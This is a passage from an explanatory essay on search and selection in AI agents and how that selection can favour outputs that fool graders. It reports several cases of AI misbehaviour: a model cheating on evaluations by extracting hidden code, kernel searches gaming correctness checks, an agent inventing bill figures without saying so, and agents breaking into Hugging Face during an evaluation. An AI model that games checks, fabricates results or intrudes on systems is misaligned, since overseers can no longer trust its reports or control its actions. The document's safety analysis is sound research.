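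*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI, on agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of the optimization runs on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics chips, the score improved but performance on the real task didn't. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. Both percentages include runs where real performance stayed flat as well as runs where it fell. The agents also received feedback after each change, so selection alone may not explain the results.

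Two of the reranking studies described earlier are closer to the best-of-n design. As the number of attempts grew, success sometimes fell in Li and colleagues' tests but kept rising in *FINEVERIFY*, whose verifier looked up evidence. More selection doesn't have to make an agent's results worse if the verifier can check the work.

Kong and colleagues also tried their improved confidence score in a software agent, using it to choose among 32 candidates at each large edit. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 65.3% to 67.3% with one model and from 23.0% to 26.9% with another. They compared this only with the agent without selection, so it is unclear whether ordinary confidence would have failed there too.

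None of these studies selects among hundreds of whole agent runs while separately measuring true quality, so it is unclear where quality would peak for an agent or how steeply it would then fall.

### Plans that fool the grader

Alex Turner, who proved the theorem on power-seeking with Tadepalli, has made a broader argument against building agents that choose plans by their scores. Suppose a developer wants an AI to make diamonds. One part of the AI, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. A perfect actor finds the plan with the highest prediction. If some plan would cause the grader to wrongly predict an absurdly large number, that plan scores higher than every plan with an accurate prediction, even if it produces no diamonds.

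Turner thinks the problem is what the actor wants. Someone who wants to have fun will reject a plan that would merely fool them into expecting fun, but someone who wants to maximize their own prediction of fun will accept it. The second kind of actor works against its own grader, and improving the grader only makes the actor look harder for the remaining errors. Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly and uses evaluations to help it plan. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid plans that corrupt its judgement.

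Critics replied that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. A developer who can't build an accurate grader may be no better at giving an agent the right values, and an agent with slightly wrong values could be just as dangerous. Turner's argument concerns the conflict inside an agent whose only aim is a high score, not how hard it is to instil the right values. It is a reasonable objection to that design, but it leaves open whether the alternative is safer.

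Another reply is that the argument applies mainly to a fixed grader. People correct their own judgement as they learn, and a grader could do the same. Such correction helps only if the grader improves faster than the actor finds its errors.

Another disagreement is about how many plans the agent compares. A realistic agent might compare two or three, which is very different from searching through every possible plan. One critic answered that a short list isn't safe in itself, because its safety depends on how the agent came up with the plans. When a scaffold samples plans from a base policy, best-of-n can make a plan that fools the grader at most n times as likely as it was under that policy. But if the actor writes its plans to score well with the grader, plans that fool it may be common before any selection.

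The experiments support part of Turner's argument. Selecting by score favours candidates whose scores are too high, and with enough selection true quality can fall below that of an ordinary sample. CodeLlama's wordy programs show that this can happen without any intention to deceive. But in best-of-n, the model isn't trying to satisfy the verifier when it writes each response, so these experiments don't test an actor that tries to get a high score. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

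The essay experiment is a closer match, because the author model received the judge's scores and tried to raise them. GPT-4 drifted less than GPT-3.5, the opposite of what we might expect if more capable authors are better at fooling judges. However, GPT-4 was also the judge, so the judge improved along with the author. A better test would keep the judge fixed while the author became more capable.

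## Measurements of how human-like agents' behaviour is

An agent with a low density ratio behaves like a human only if its base policy does. Researchers have measured how well pretrained models match people and how far later training moves them. Most of these measurements come from psychology experiments and mathematics problems, not from agents that search.

### What can be measured

A program can feed a finished trajectory back into the pretrained model and record the probability of each token the agent wrote. The product is tiny for any long run, so papers usually report perplexity, which averages over the T tokens y written in response to a prompt x:

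$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin flip. Text with low perplexity is likely, but it may not be typical. Suppose a programmer takes the usual step 90% of the time and a single alternative the other 10%. The most likely record of 100 steps contains no alternatives and has a perplexity of 1.11, while an ordinary record contains about ten and has a perplexity of 1.38. Only about 1 run in 38,000 would contain no alternatives, so an agent that always took the usual step would have lower perplexity than real programmers but behave unlike them.

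Another option is the KL divergence between a reward-trained model and its pretrained parent. It requires probabilities from both models, so outsiders can usually compute it only when the weights are public. It also counts every change in behaviour, regardless of importance. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model on mathematics problems, and it learned to begin its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". If its parent began with "Alright" once in 1,000 answers, this harmless habit would add 6.9 nats to the divergence, while a disastrous behaviour that appeared once in 100,000 runs would add almost nothing.

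Researchers can also record people and agents doing the same task and compare their actions. This method needs no probabilities and is the only one of these measurements that involves people. But recordings are expensive, so samples are small, and the result depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the work into steps.

### Predicting people's choices

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants, with nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed a key to show whether a compound such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was a real English word. The researchers compared the probability that a pretrained model gave each human response with the probability given by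 versions of the model that had received further training.

The pretrained model predicted people's behaviour better in almost every comparison. Its average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over models trained to reason and 0.07 over models trained to process images. These differences are small, but the one for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2, an open model, to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Pretrained models improved over the same generations, so the widening gap comes from the later training.

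Binz and colleagues found that after such training, a model's top prediction matched people's responses less often. Such training also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, but this alone would not change how often the top prediction matches, so it cannot fully explain the worse fit to variable human behaviour. Further training does not always worsen the fit. Centaur, a model trained on part of an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its parent did, even on new tasks (a difference of 0.28).

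This is good evidence that current training methods move models away from people, but the test measures how unlikely people's behaviour is under the model. For safety, it is more useful to measure how unlikely the model's behaviour is for people. A low score means that people rarely do anything to which the model assigns a low probability, but Cohen and colleagues showed that such a model may still do things that people never do. The experiments also allow only a few responses, so neither a participant nor a model could do anything drastic.

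### People and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared people and agents step by step on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The researchers hired three professionals for each task and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. They also recorded four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open scaffold OpenHands run with two different models. This gave 48 human and 64 agent trajectories. A program split each recording where the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged the pieces into labelled steps and matched them between recordings. The researchers then corrected the matches by hand.

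Agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. People who worked without AI tools shared 84.0% with one another, so by this measure the agents were about as similar to people as people were to each other. But the task requires many of these steps, since anyone who turns a spreadsheet into slides has to open the spreadsheet first.

The similarity largely disappeared one level down. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even logo design, while people mostly used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. At this level, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of those who did not.

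An agent's step can also be counted as matching a person's when the agent did something different. One agent couldn't read the numbers in images of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues note that the labels on such steps often repeat the user's instruction. A record of this run could therefore contain a step called "extract data from the bills", which would match what a person did.

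The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may read images better. The study also didn't compare the attempts a scaffold selected with those it discarded. Researchers could do this with a simple extension of the reranking experiments described earlier, by keeping all the attempts and checking whether the selected ones match human recordings less often than the discarded ones.

Developers can measure part of the effect of selection without human recordings by comparing an agent's runs with and without reranking. If an agent edits the tests in 10 of 1,000 ordinary runs and in 80 of 1,000 runs with reranking, the density ratio for editing tests is about 8. This works for any behaviour that is common enough to count and easy to recognise.

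### Does reward training leave the pretrained model's range?

If reward training only makes a model do more often what it already did sometimes, then knowledge of the pretrained model still helps to predict the trained one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward training has only this effect, using mathematics, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. Models made up to about 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reward training, and the paper measured the oracle rate, which is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. The paper calls the model before reward training the "base model", but some tests began with models that had already learned to follow instructions, so "starting model" is clearer here.

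The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the starting model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

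They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the starting model and found it was low, in the range of the starting model's own most likely answers. They conclude that the starting model already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths, which is a strong claim to base on two problems with 16 answers each. By contrast, a model trained to copy worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems at every number of attempts.

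Even if the conclusion is right, behaviour could still change a lot. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has made correct solutions 256 times as likely, which is the largest increase best-of-256 could achieve.

#### Replies

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reached a similar result with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Across all their tests, one trained model and its starting model had 2,388 solved problems in common. The starting model alone solved another 175, and the trained model alone solved another 48. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the trained version of a related model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

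Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so it could in principle produce any text. Training changes whether an answer is likely enough to appear in practice. Their main starting model had already learned from another AI model's reasoning, so this comparison measures distance from that starting model, not from one trained only to predict human text.

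Other papers found more expansion. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that failed on every maze with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts per maze. Reward training then raised its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%. Failing 512 times on a maze is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6%, so these failures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the starting model could not have found a valid solution with any number of samples.

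According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training makes a model able to solve some new problems but unable to solve others it could solve before, so the total can fall despite the gains. When training updates came only from problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of problems a model can solve narrows early in training and can widen if training continues long enough.

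The evidence suggests that reward training mostly makes existing successes more reliable and occasionally adds new ones, but this evidence comes mainly from problems with a single written answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that the range of successes may have stayed narrow partly because the models never interacted with an environment over many turns. Agents trained through such interaction may therefore have moved further from their starting models.

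### Similar gains from sampling alone

If reward training mostly makes a model's already likely answers even likelier, a sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability p(x) of each complete text to a power α and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. They used α = 4, so a text twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

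No program can compute this for every possible text, so their method approximates it by repeated revision.

```
repeat until the answer is complete:
    write the next block of 192 tokens
    repeat 10 times:
        pick a random point in the text so far
        rewrite everything after that point
        accept or reject the rewrite at random, favouring likelier text
```

The probability of accepting a rewrite x′ in place of the current text x is

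$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where q is the probability of proposing one text from the other. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that the method proposes some rewrites more often than others. There is no verifier, and the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely tokens, but one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single complete text with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three with 20% each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling is more likely to choose the second opening, because its total probability is higher (60%). Power sampling is more likely to choose the first, because it leads to the most likely complete text.

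The table shows some of Karan and Du's results alongside those from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the method on newer models and harder problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Karan and Du) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Karan and Du) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
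| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Karan and Du's method came close to reward training on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming test that the reward-trained model had not been trained for. However, lower temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of the MATH500 gain. Zhang and colleagues already used a fairly low temperature for ordinary sampling, which may be why power sampling added little in their tests. On AIME, a set of competition problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result. Sampling can therefore reproduce much of the benefit of reward training on easier problems, but so far not on hard ones.

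#### A few changed words

Zhang and colleagues then tested where the benefit of training comes from. They let the starting model write each answer, but inserted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the starting model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the opening word, "Alright", raised accuracy to 13.2%. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

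*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports that power sampling departs from the starting model mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain.

Small changes like these can add up to a large distance. The mixed answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. If the starting model gave each of those 250 tokens a probability of one quarter, the whole answer is about 350 nats from the starting model, even though the average is less than 0.06 nats per token.

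#### Likely text and likely behaviour

Power sampling favours outputs to which the model already gives high probability, so it might seem a safe kind of search. In the booking example, if every honest repair is exactly the same patch, with a probability of 30%, power sampling with α = 4 makes the 1% cheat roughly 800,000 times less likely than the honest repair.

But suppose that the honest and failing patches are spread over many wordings, each with a probability of 0.1%, while the cheat is always worded the same way. The cheat is now the most likely single text, and power sampling returns it 91% of the time, because the method favours likely wordings even when the behaviour is rare.

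Karan and Du's measurements also show why likelihood is a poor test of closeness to the pretrained model. The reward-trained model's answers clustered where the pretrained model's probabilities were highest, well above those of the pretrained model's ordinary answers. Average log-probability would therefore rate the reward-trained model's answers as closer to the pretrained model than the pretrained model's own answers.

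### When the likely next step is a reckless one

A check based on perplexity can miss reckless behaviour if the text the language model is continuing is already about someone reckless. Suppose an agent's history shows that it has disabled two failing tests and described this as progress. The likeliest continuation may be that it disables a third. If the pretrained model gives that action a probability of 95%, the check would not flag it, even though a programmer who took over at that point might well restore the two tests.

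With five candidates per step, search with a flawed verifier can make the first reckless action up to five times as likely as it would be without selection. If later actions follow from it without further selection, each has a density ratio of 1 given the history, so a monitor that checked only those steps would miss the effect of the earlier selection.

Prompts that describe a good character don't fully solve this. Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a prompt that begins by telling the model it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task. The model might respond as someone who only believes they are good. Binz and colleagues also found that describing a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely improved predictions of that person's choices. To find out what a person would do, researchers would have to give people the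 same half-finished run and record how they continue it.

### Does more power mean less safety?

Jermyn mainly argues that a quantilizer built on a model of human behaviour can gain power only by becoming less safe. As in the biologist example, stronger selection returns rarer samples, which may be more capable but may also imitate unusual people or AI systems. Selection also takes a lot of compute, since each extra bit doubles the number of samples. Jermyn expects developers to gain more from training a larger model for longer than from stronger selection.

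The danger from a model imitating AI systems depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the model imitates an ordinary programmer in 99.9% of runs and a deceptive AI in the rest. On an easy task, the programmer succeeds half the time and the AI always succeeds, so the AI wrote only 0.2% of the successful attempts. On a hard task, the programmer succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the AI succeeds half the time, so the AI wrote 83% of the successful attempts. A scaffold that retries until an attempt succeeds will usually return the AI's work there.

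However, Jermyn's claim is too strong as a general rule. If the tests for the booking bug rejected the cheating patch, selection would raise the share of honest repairs from 30% to 100%. The honest repair is ordinary work, so selecting it makes the agent more capable without making it less human-like. The trade-off between capability and human-likeness is most worrying on tasks where ordinary people would almost never succeed.

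One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score without a generative model, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter added that they aren't meant to be safer than the generative models they are built on. This is a good defence of Taylor's original proposal, since a maximizer may choose an action that no person would consider. But a developer deciding whether to add best-of-100 to an existing agent has to compare the agent with and without selection, as Jermyn does.

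An agent that is only as capable as a person could still be valuable if it works faster. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully.

#### Training on the selected outputs

Another commenter suggested training the model repeatedly on its own outputs, so that its standard for good work rises gradually and it never has to imitate an extraordinary person. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but not very reassuring, because a path from an average person to a dangerous system could be just as gradual.

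The density ratio would also be misleading if it were measured from the latest model each time. If a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-10 outputs exactly, and does so three times, a behaviour can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was originally, but none of the three measured ratios would exceed 10.

### Learned policies and direct optimizers

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes two ways of producing a good action. A direct optimizer works out the best action when it meets a new situation, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies what it has already learned from many examples about which actions tend to suit which situations. It is called amortized because the large amount of computation used for learning is spread over many later uses. A language model sampled once is mostly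 an amortized optimizer.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring action, however strange, whereas more computing power makes a learned policy a better model of its training examples. Millidge argues that if those examples give little weight to dangerous actions, a better model should be safer, and the main risk is that the policy generalizes badly to new situations.

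This also gives some reason to doubt that a model could imitate a superhuman AI. Millidge uses the example of asking a model for a textbook from 2100. The training data contains no such book, so a better model would write what people today imagine such a book might contain. Similarly, a model that convincingly portrays a brilliant AI may show no more intelligence than the people who wrote the stories it learned from.

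Commenters questioned how much safety the distinction provides. One objected that any behaviour can be described as modelling some distribution, so describing a system this way doesn't show that it is safe. A network might also have learned to search internally, which Millidge thought would be difficult in a single pass but possible over many, since a model can read what it has already written. Another commenter expected people to build direct optimizers outside the network, on top of a learned policy. A scaffold with tree search is an optimizer of this kind.

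Such an agent is a hybrid by Millidge's definitions. Another example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program in which a learned policy suggested promising moves and a search chose among them. Millidge expected the most capable future systems to be hybrids too, and to rely mostly on their learned part.

How far search turns a learned policy into a direct optimizer depends on how often it selects. With best-of-100, the learned policy still largely determines the output, but as the number of samples grows, best-of-n approaches picking the highest-scoring output the model can write.

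Selecting at every step moves an agent away from human-like behaviour much faster than selecting once, because the density ratios of the steps multiply. The learned policy still limits each step, but the search can combine fairly ordinary actions into a plan that no person would have carried out in full.

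## What agents that retry and search have done in practice

Reports of agents at work usually describe a single set-up without a comparison. If an agent exploits its scorer, the scaffold may have selected a rare attempt, reward training may have made the behaviour common, or the model may have found the exploit through long reasoning within one attempt. To distinguish these explanations, it helps to know whether the behaviour appears in single attempts and whether the model's weights changed while it spread.

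### One model, three time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

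The last column of the table applies each scoring rule to ten made-up runs: three honest successes, four cheats and three failures.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the made-up example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
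| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 70% |

Changing how a few long tasks are scored can shift the horizon substantially. That interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes Sol is not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

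Selection among runs isn't needed to explain the cheating, since METR describes no such selection. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the difference lies in the model and so probably in its training. Reasoning during the run probably mattered too, because METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect cheating rates. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

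When cheating is already this common, search can't make it many times more common. In the made-up example, a scaffold that picked at random among the passing runs would return a cheating run 57% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Selection played a much larger part in an evolutionary program search, which keeps a pool of scored programs and has a model write new ones based on the best so far. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind at Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, for faster CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The search started from 250 KernelBench tasks written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

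```
pool = one working kernel
repeat for several generations:
    show the models up to five correct kernels, slowest first
    sample four new kernels
    compare each one's output with PyTorch's, and time it
    add the results to the pool
return the fastest kernel that passed the comparison
```

The proposals came from o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The median speedup over PyTorch across all tasks was 1.34 times, but on the project's web page, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of up to 381 times.

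Some of the fastest kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer had not done the computation they were meant to do, because the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Gareth Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) mentions that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues had also checked their top kernels for trivial or exploitative code, but a Twitter user, @main_horse, helped test the published kernels and identified the memory exploit.

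Sakana apologised, strengthened the evaluation code and promised a revision. Its paper says the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". The statement Halfacree quotes instead says "a number of cases", and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

#### How much of the speedup was false?

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision later that year as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the search, with newer models, on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with faults that a kernel could exploit. They also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several kinds of input.

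In one of the excluded tasks, the calculation ends by converting a list of numbers into shares that add up to one. The list has only one entry, so the share is always 1. A kernel that hard-coded this value ran about 124 times as fast as PyTorch. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a similar task whose answer is always zero, and reports that models frequently just wrote zeros. The paper acknowledges that this is arguably a valid optimization of the task as written, though not the one its designers wanted.

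The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 overstates the amount of cheating. More than two-thirds of the excluded tasks failed only the revised paper's check for PyTorch code that was inefficient or did redundant work. In one of them, the kernel multiplied each row of a matrix by a single number, as a good programmer would, and ran 51 times as fast as a wasteful PyTorch version. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show much about whether the search can speed up code that people have already written well.

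#### Selection or the models themselves?

Selection probably explains how the memory exploit reached the published results. The search didn't change the model's weights, and a kernel that skips the work usually runs faster than one that does it. Sakana's archive contains 30,615 kernels, or about 122 per task. If one in 1,000 independent proposals had used the exploit, about 11% of tasks would have had at least one such kernel, and it would probably have been selected for most of those tasks.

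The proposals weren't independent, however, because a kernel that fooled the correctness check could appear in later prompts as a good example for the models to copy. The limit for best-of-n doesn't apply to a search with this kind of feedback. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the programs a search uses to generate new ones, wasting the rest of the search.

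Other suspicious speedups appeared before the evolutionary search began, when each model had up to ten attempts to translate PyTorch code into a working kernel. DeepSeek-R1 produced one kernel 112 times as fast as PyTorch and another 59 times as fast. The revised paper excluded both tasks, partly because their outputs barely depend on the input. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning training or its long reasoning may have helped it find shortcuts. But the other reasoning models in the same test, o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, never exceeded nine times PyTorch's speed, so DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

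### Later program searches

Some later exploits look more like ordinary mistakes that happened to score well. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. The evaluator did not check how many items each program kept, so a program could score well by keeping more than the limit. The researchers added a check for this.

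A second exploit appeared in round 1,264 of another run, when the search altered code it was supposed to leave alone. The search tool, OpenEvolve, marks which part of a file may change, but it didn't enforce the marks, and its default prompt didn't mention them. The researchers discarded that program and reported one from round 1,073 instead. Selection is enough to explain this exploit, because a model that hasn't been told which code is off limits will sometimes edit it, and over a thousand rounds an edit that raises the score is likely to survive.

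That explanation is less convincing for an example from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) said that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. A programmer is unlikely to do this by accident, so the model's ingenuity probably mattered as well as selection. The paper describes such exploits as a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments. Before each search, a separate agent looked for known loopholes in the user's set-up. This helped, but new exploits still often emerged during the search.

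Exploits also seem to depend on how much a search can change at once. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that they were significantly more frequent and subtler when models could rewrite whole files than when they made limited edits. Rewriting a whole file gives the model more ways to alter code that the evaluator relies on, even if selection is no stronger.

#### Perfect scores that don't transfer

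A search can also overfit to the tasks it is scored on. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over scaffolds for agents that write code, where the code has to work and block a known attack. When the search accepted scaffolds based on raw feedback from 30 tasks, one scaffold got a perfect score on all of them, while the original scored 46.7%. The researchers then read the winning agent's trajectories and found that its code wasn't secure. In other runs, the search repeatedly produced scaffolds that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in those 30 tasks.

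In this case, selection acts on the scaffold itself. A single later run of the winning scaffold, with no search, would still show the effects of all the earlier selection. A density ratio comparing the scaffold with and without reranking would not measure those effects.

In a milder case, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search sometimes exploited its evaluator, and the evolved probes improved less on separate tests than their search scores had suggested. This resembles the early part of an over-optimization curve, before true quality starts to fall.

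#### A search that left its evaluator alone

Program search doesn't always lead to such exploits. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) includes an audit of 90 runs in which persistent agents designed algorithms. Of the 131 evaluations that failed, 120 returned an error message containing the location of the evaluator's files. None of the programs used that location or read files outside their own temporary folder, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the evaluator file or the hidden test data.

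Two runs used the error messages in ways the researchers hadn't planned. In one, the model first tested whether it would see the text of an error. It then wrote a program that tried about 150 rules on data it had generated itself and put the rankings in an error message. In the other, the program returned its own internal counters. Neither run obtained any hidden data. Both used a "No-analysis" version of the system, so the models may have been doing this because they had no other way to run their own experiments.

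Selection doesn't explain the first of these, because the model tested the channel before using it. That looks like deliberate reasoning across attempts. The audit is still reassuring about these tasks and models, but with no cases in 90 independent runs, the true rate of reading the evaluator could be as high as about 3%. That rate would matter to a developer who ran thousands of searches.

### Exploits learned in training

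Reward training can spread an exploit much as an evolutionary search does, but the result lasts longer. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run for the AI company's Laguna M.1 model. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. The developers became suspicious because there was no similar jump on other benchmarks, and they soon found an exploit.

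In this case the weights changed, so if the developers hadn't noticed, the model would have kept the habit even in single attempts without search. An exploit that comes only from search disappears when a developer turns the search off, unless someone has saved the winning program or scaffold. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that models converge on in training. Papers on program search also use it for exploits that arise while the weights stay fixed, so the term alone doesn't show whether an exploit came from training or search.

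In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The role of training is still unclear, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour.

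### Which cases come to light

People tend to notice striking exploits. They are likely to check a kernel that runs 381 times as fast as PyTorch, but may never check one that gains 5% by skipping a small step. Published cases therefore probably miss many small exploits. They also can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because researchers rarely write up searches in which nothing went wrong. The audit in *AgenticEvolve* is useful because it covers every reported run.

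Almost all the models in these cases had also had reward training, which moves the base policy away from human behaviour before any search starts. The cases therefore don't show what would happen if a scaffold searched over the outputs of a model trained only to predict human text. They also come from research systems and evaluations, so they are a poor guide to how commercial coding products choose among parallel attempts.

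Sakana's public archive could help separate the causes because it includes failed and slow kernels as well as the winners. A researcher could compare how often an exploit appears among the models' first proposals and among the winning kernels.

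## Limits on search, and what each one preserves

Selecting among five candidates at each of ten steps can make a course of action up to 9.8 million times as likely as it would be without selection. A developer can lower this maximum by making the scaffold select less often or less strictly. Another kind of limit leaves selection unchanged but keeps the search away from actions with permanent effects.

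### An allowance for the whole run

The developer can fix a total density ratio in advance and divide it among the steps. Because the ratios multiply, a total limit of 100 over ten steps gives each step the tenth root of 100, or about 1.58. A scaffold that picks at random from the top fraction q of actions uses a ratio of 1/q, so it must pick from the top 63%. If the same total is divided among 100 steps, each step gets a ratio of about 1.047, and the scaffold must pick from the top 95.5%.

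A scaffold can come close to this by drawing three actions, discarding the one with the lowest score and picking at random between the other two. Each draw has at most a one-half chance of being returned, so no action becomes more than 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as likely as it would be without selection. Over ten steps, the scaffold samples 30 actions, and any sequence of actions becomes at most 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely.

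The steps don't need equal shares of the allowance. The scaffold could use all of it on one decision with 100 candidates, or split it between two decisions with ten candidates each, and sample normally everywhere else. It can also set the shares during the run, as long as the product of the ratios never exceeds 100 on any path. For the booking bug, the choice of repair should probably get more of the allowance than the choice of which file to open.

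Under this limit, a harm that occurs in one in a million ordinary runs can occur in at most one in 10,000 selected runs, whichever verifier is used.

The allowance is an untested calculation, but a made-up example gives some idea of how much it limits the gains from search. Suppose each step's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the steps are independent, and a run's score is the total over ten steps. An ordinary run scores 5 on average. Choosing the best of five actions at every step raises the average to 8.3, while an allowance of 100, spread evenly over the steps, raises it to 6.8. Using the same allowance for a single choice from the top 1% of finished runs gives about 7.4, but the scaffold then has to generate hundreds of complete runs.

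### Selecting finished runs or plans

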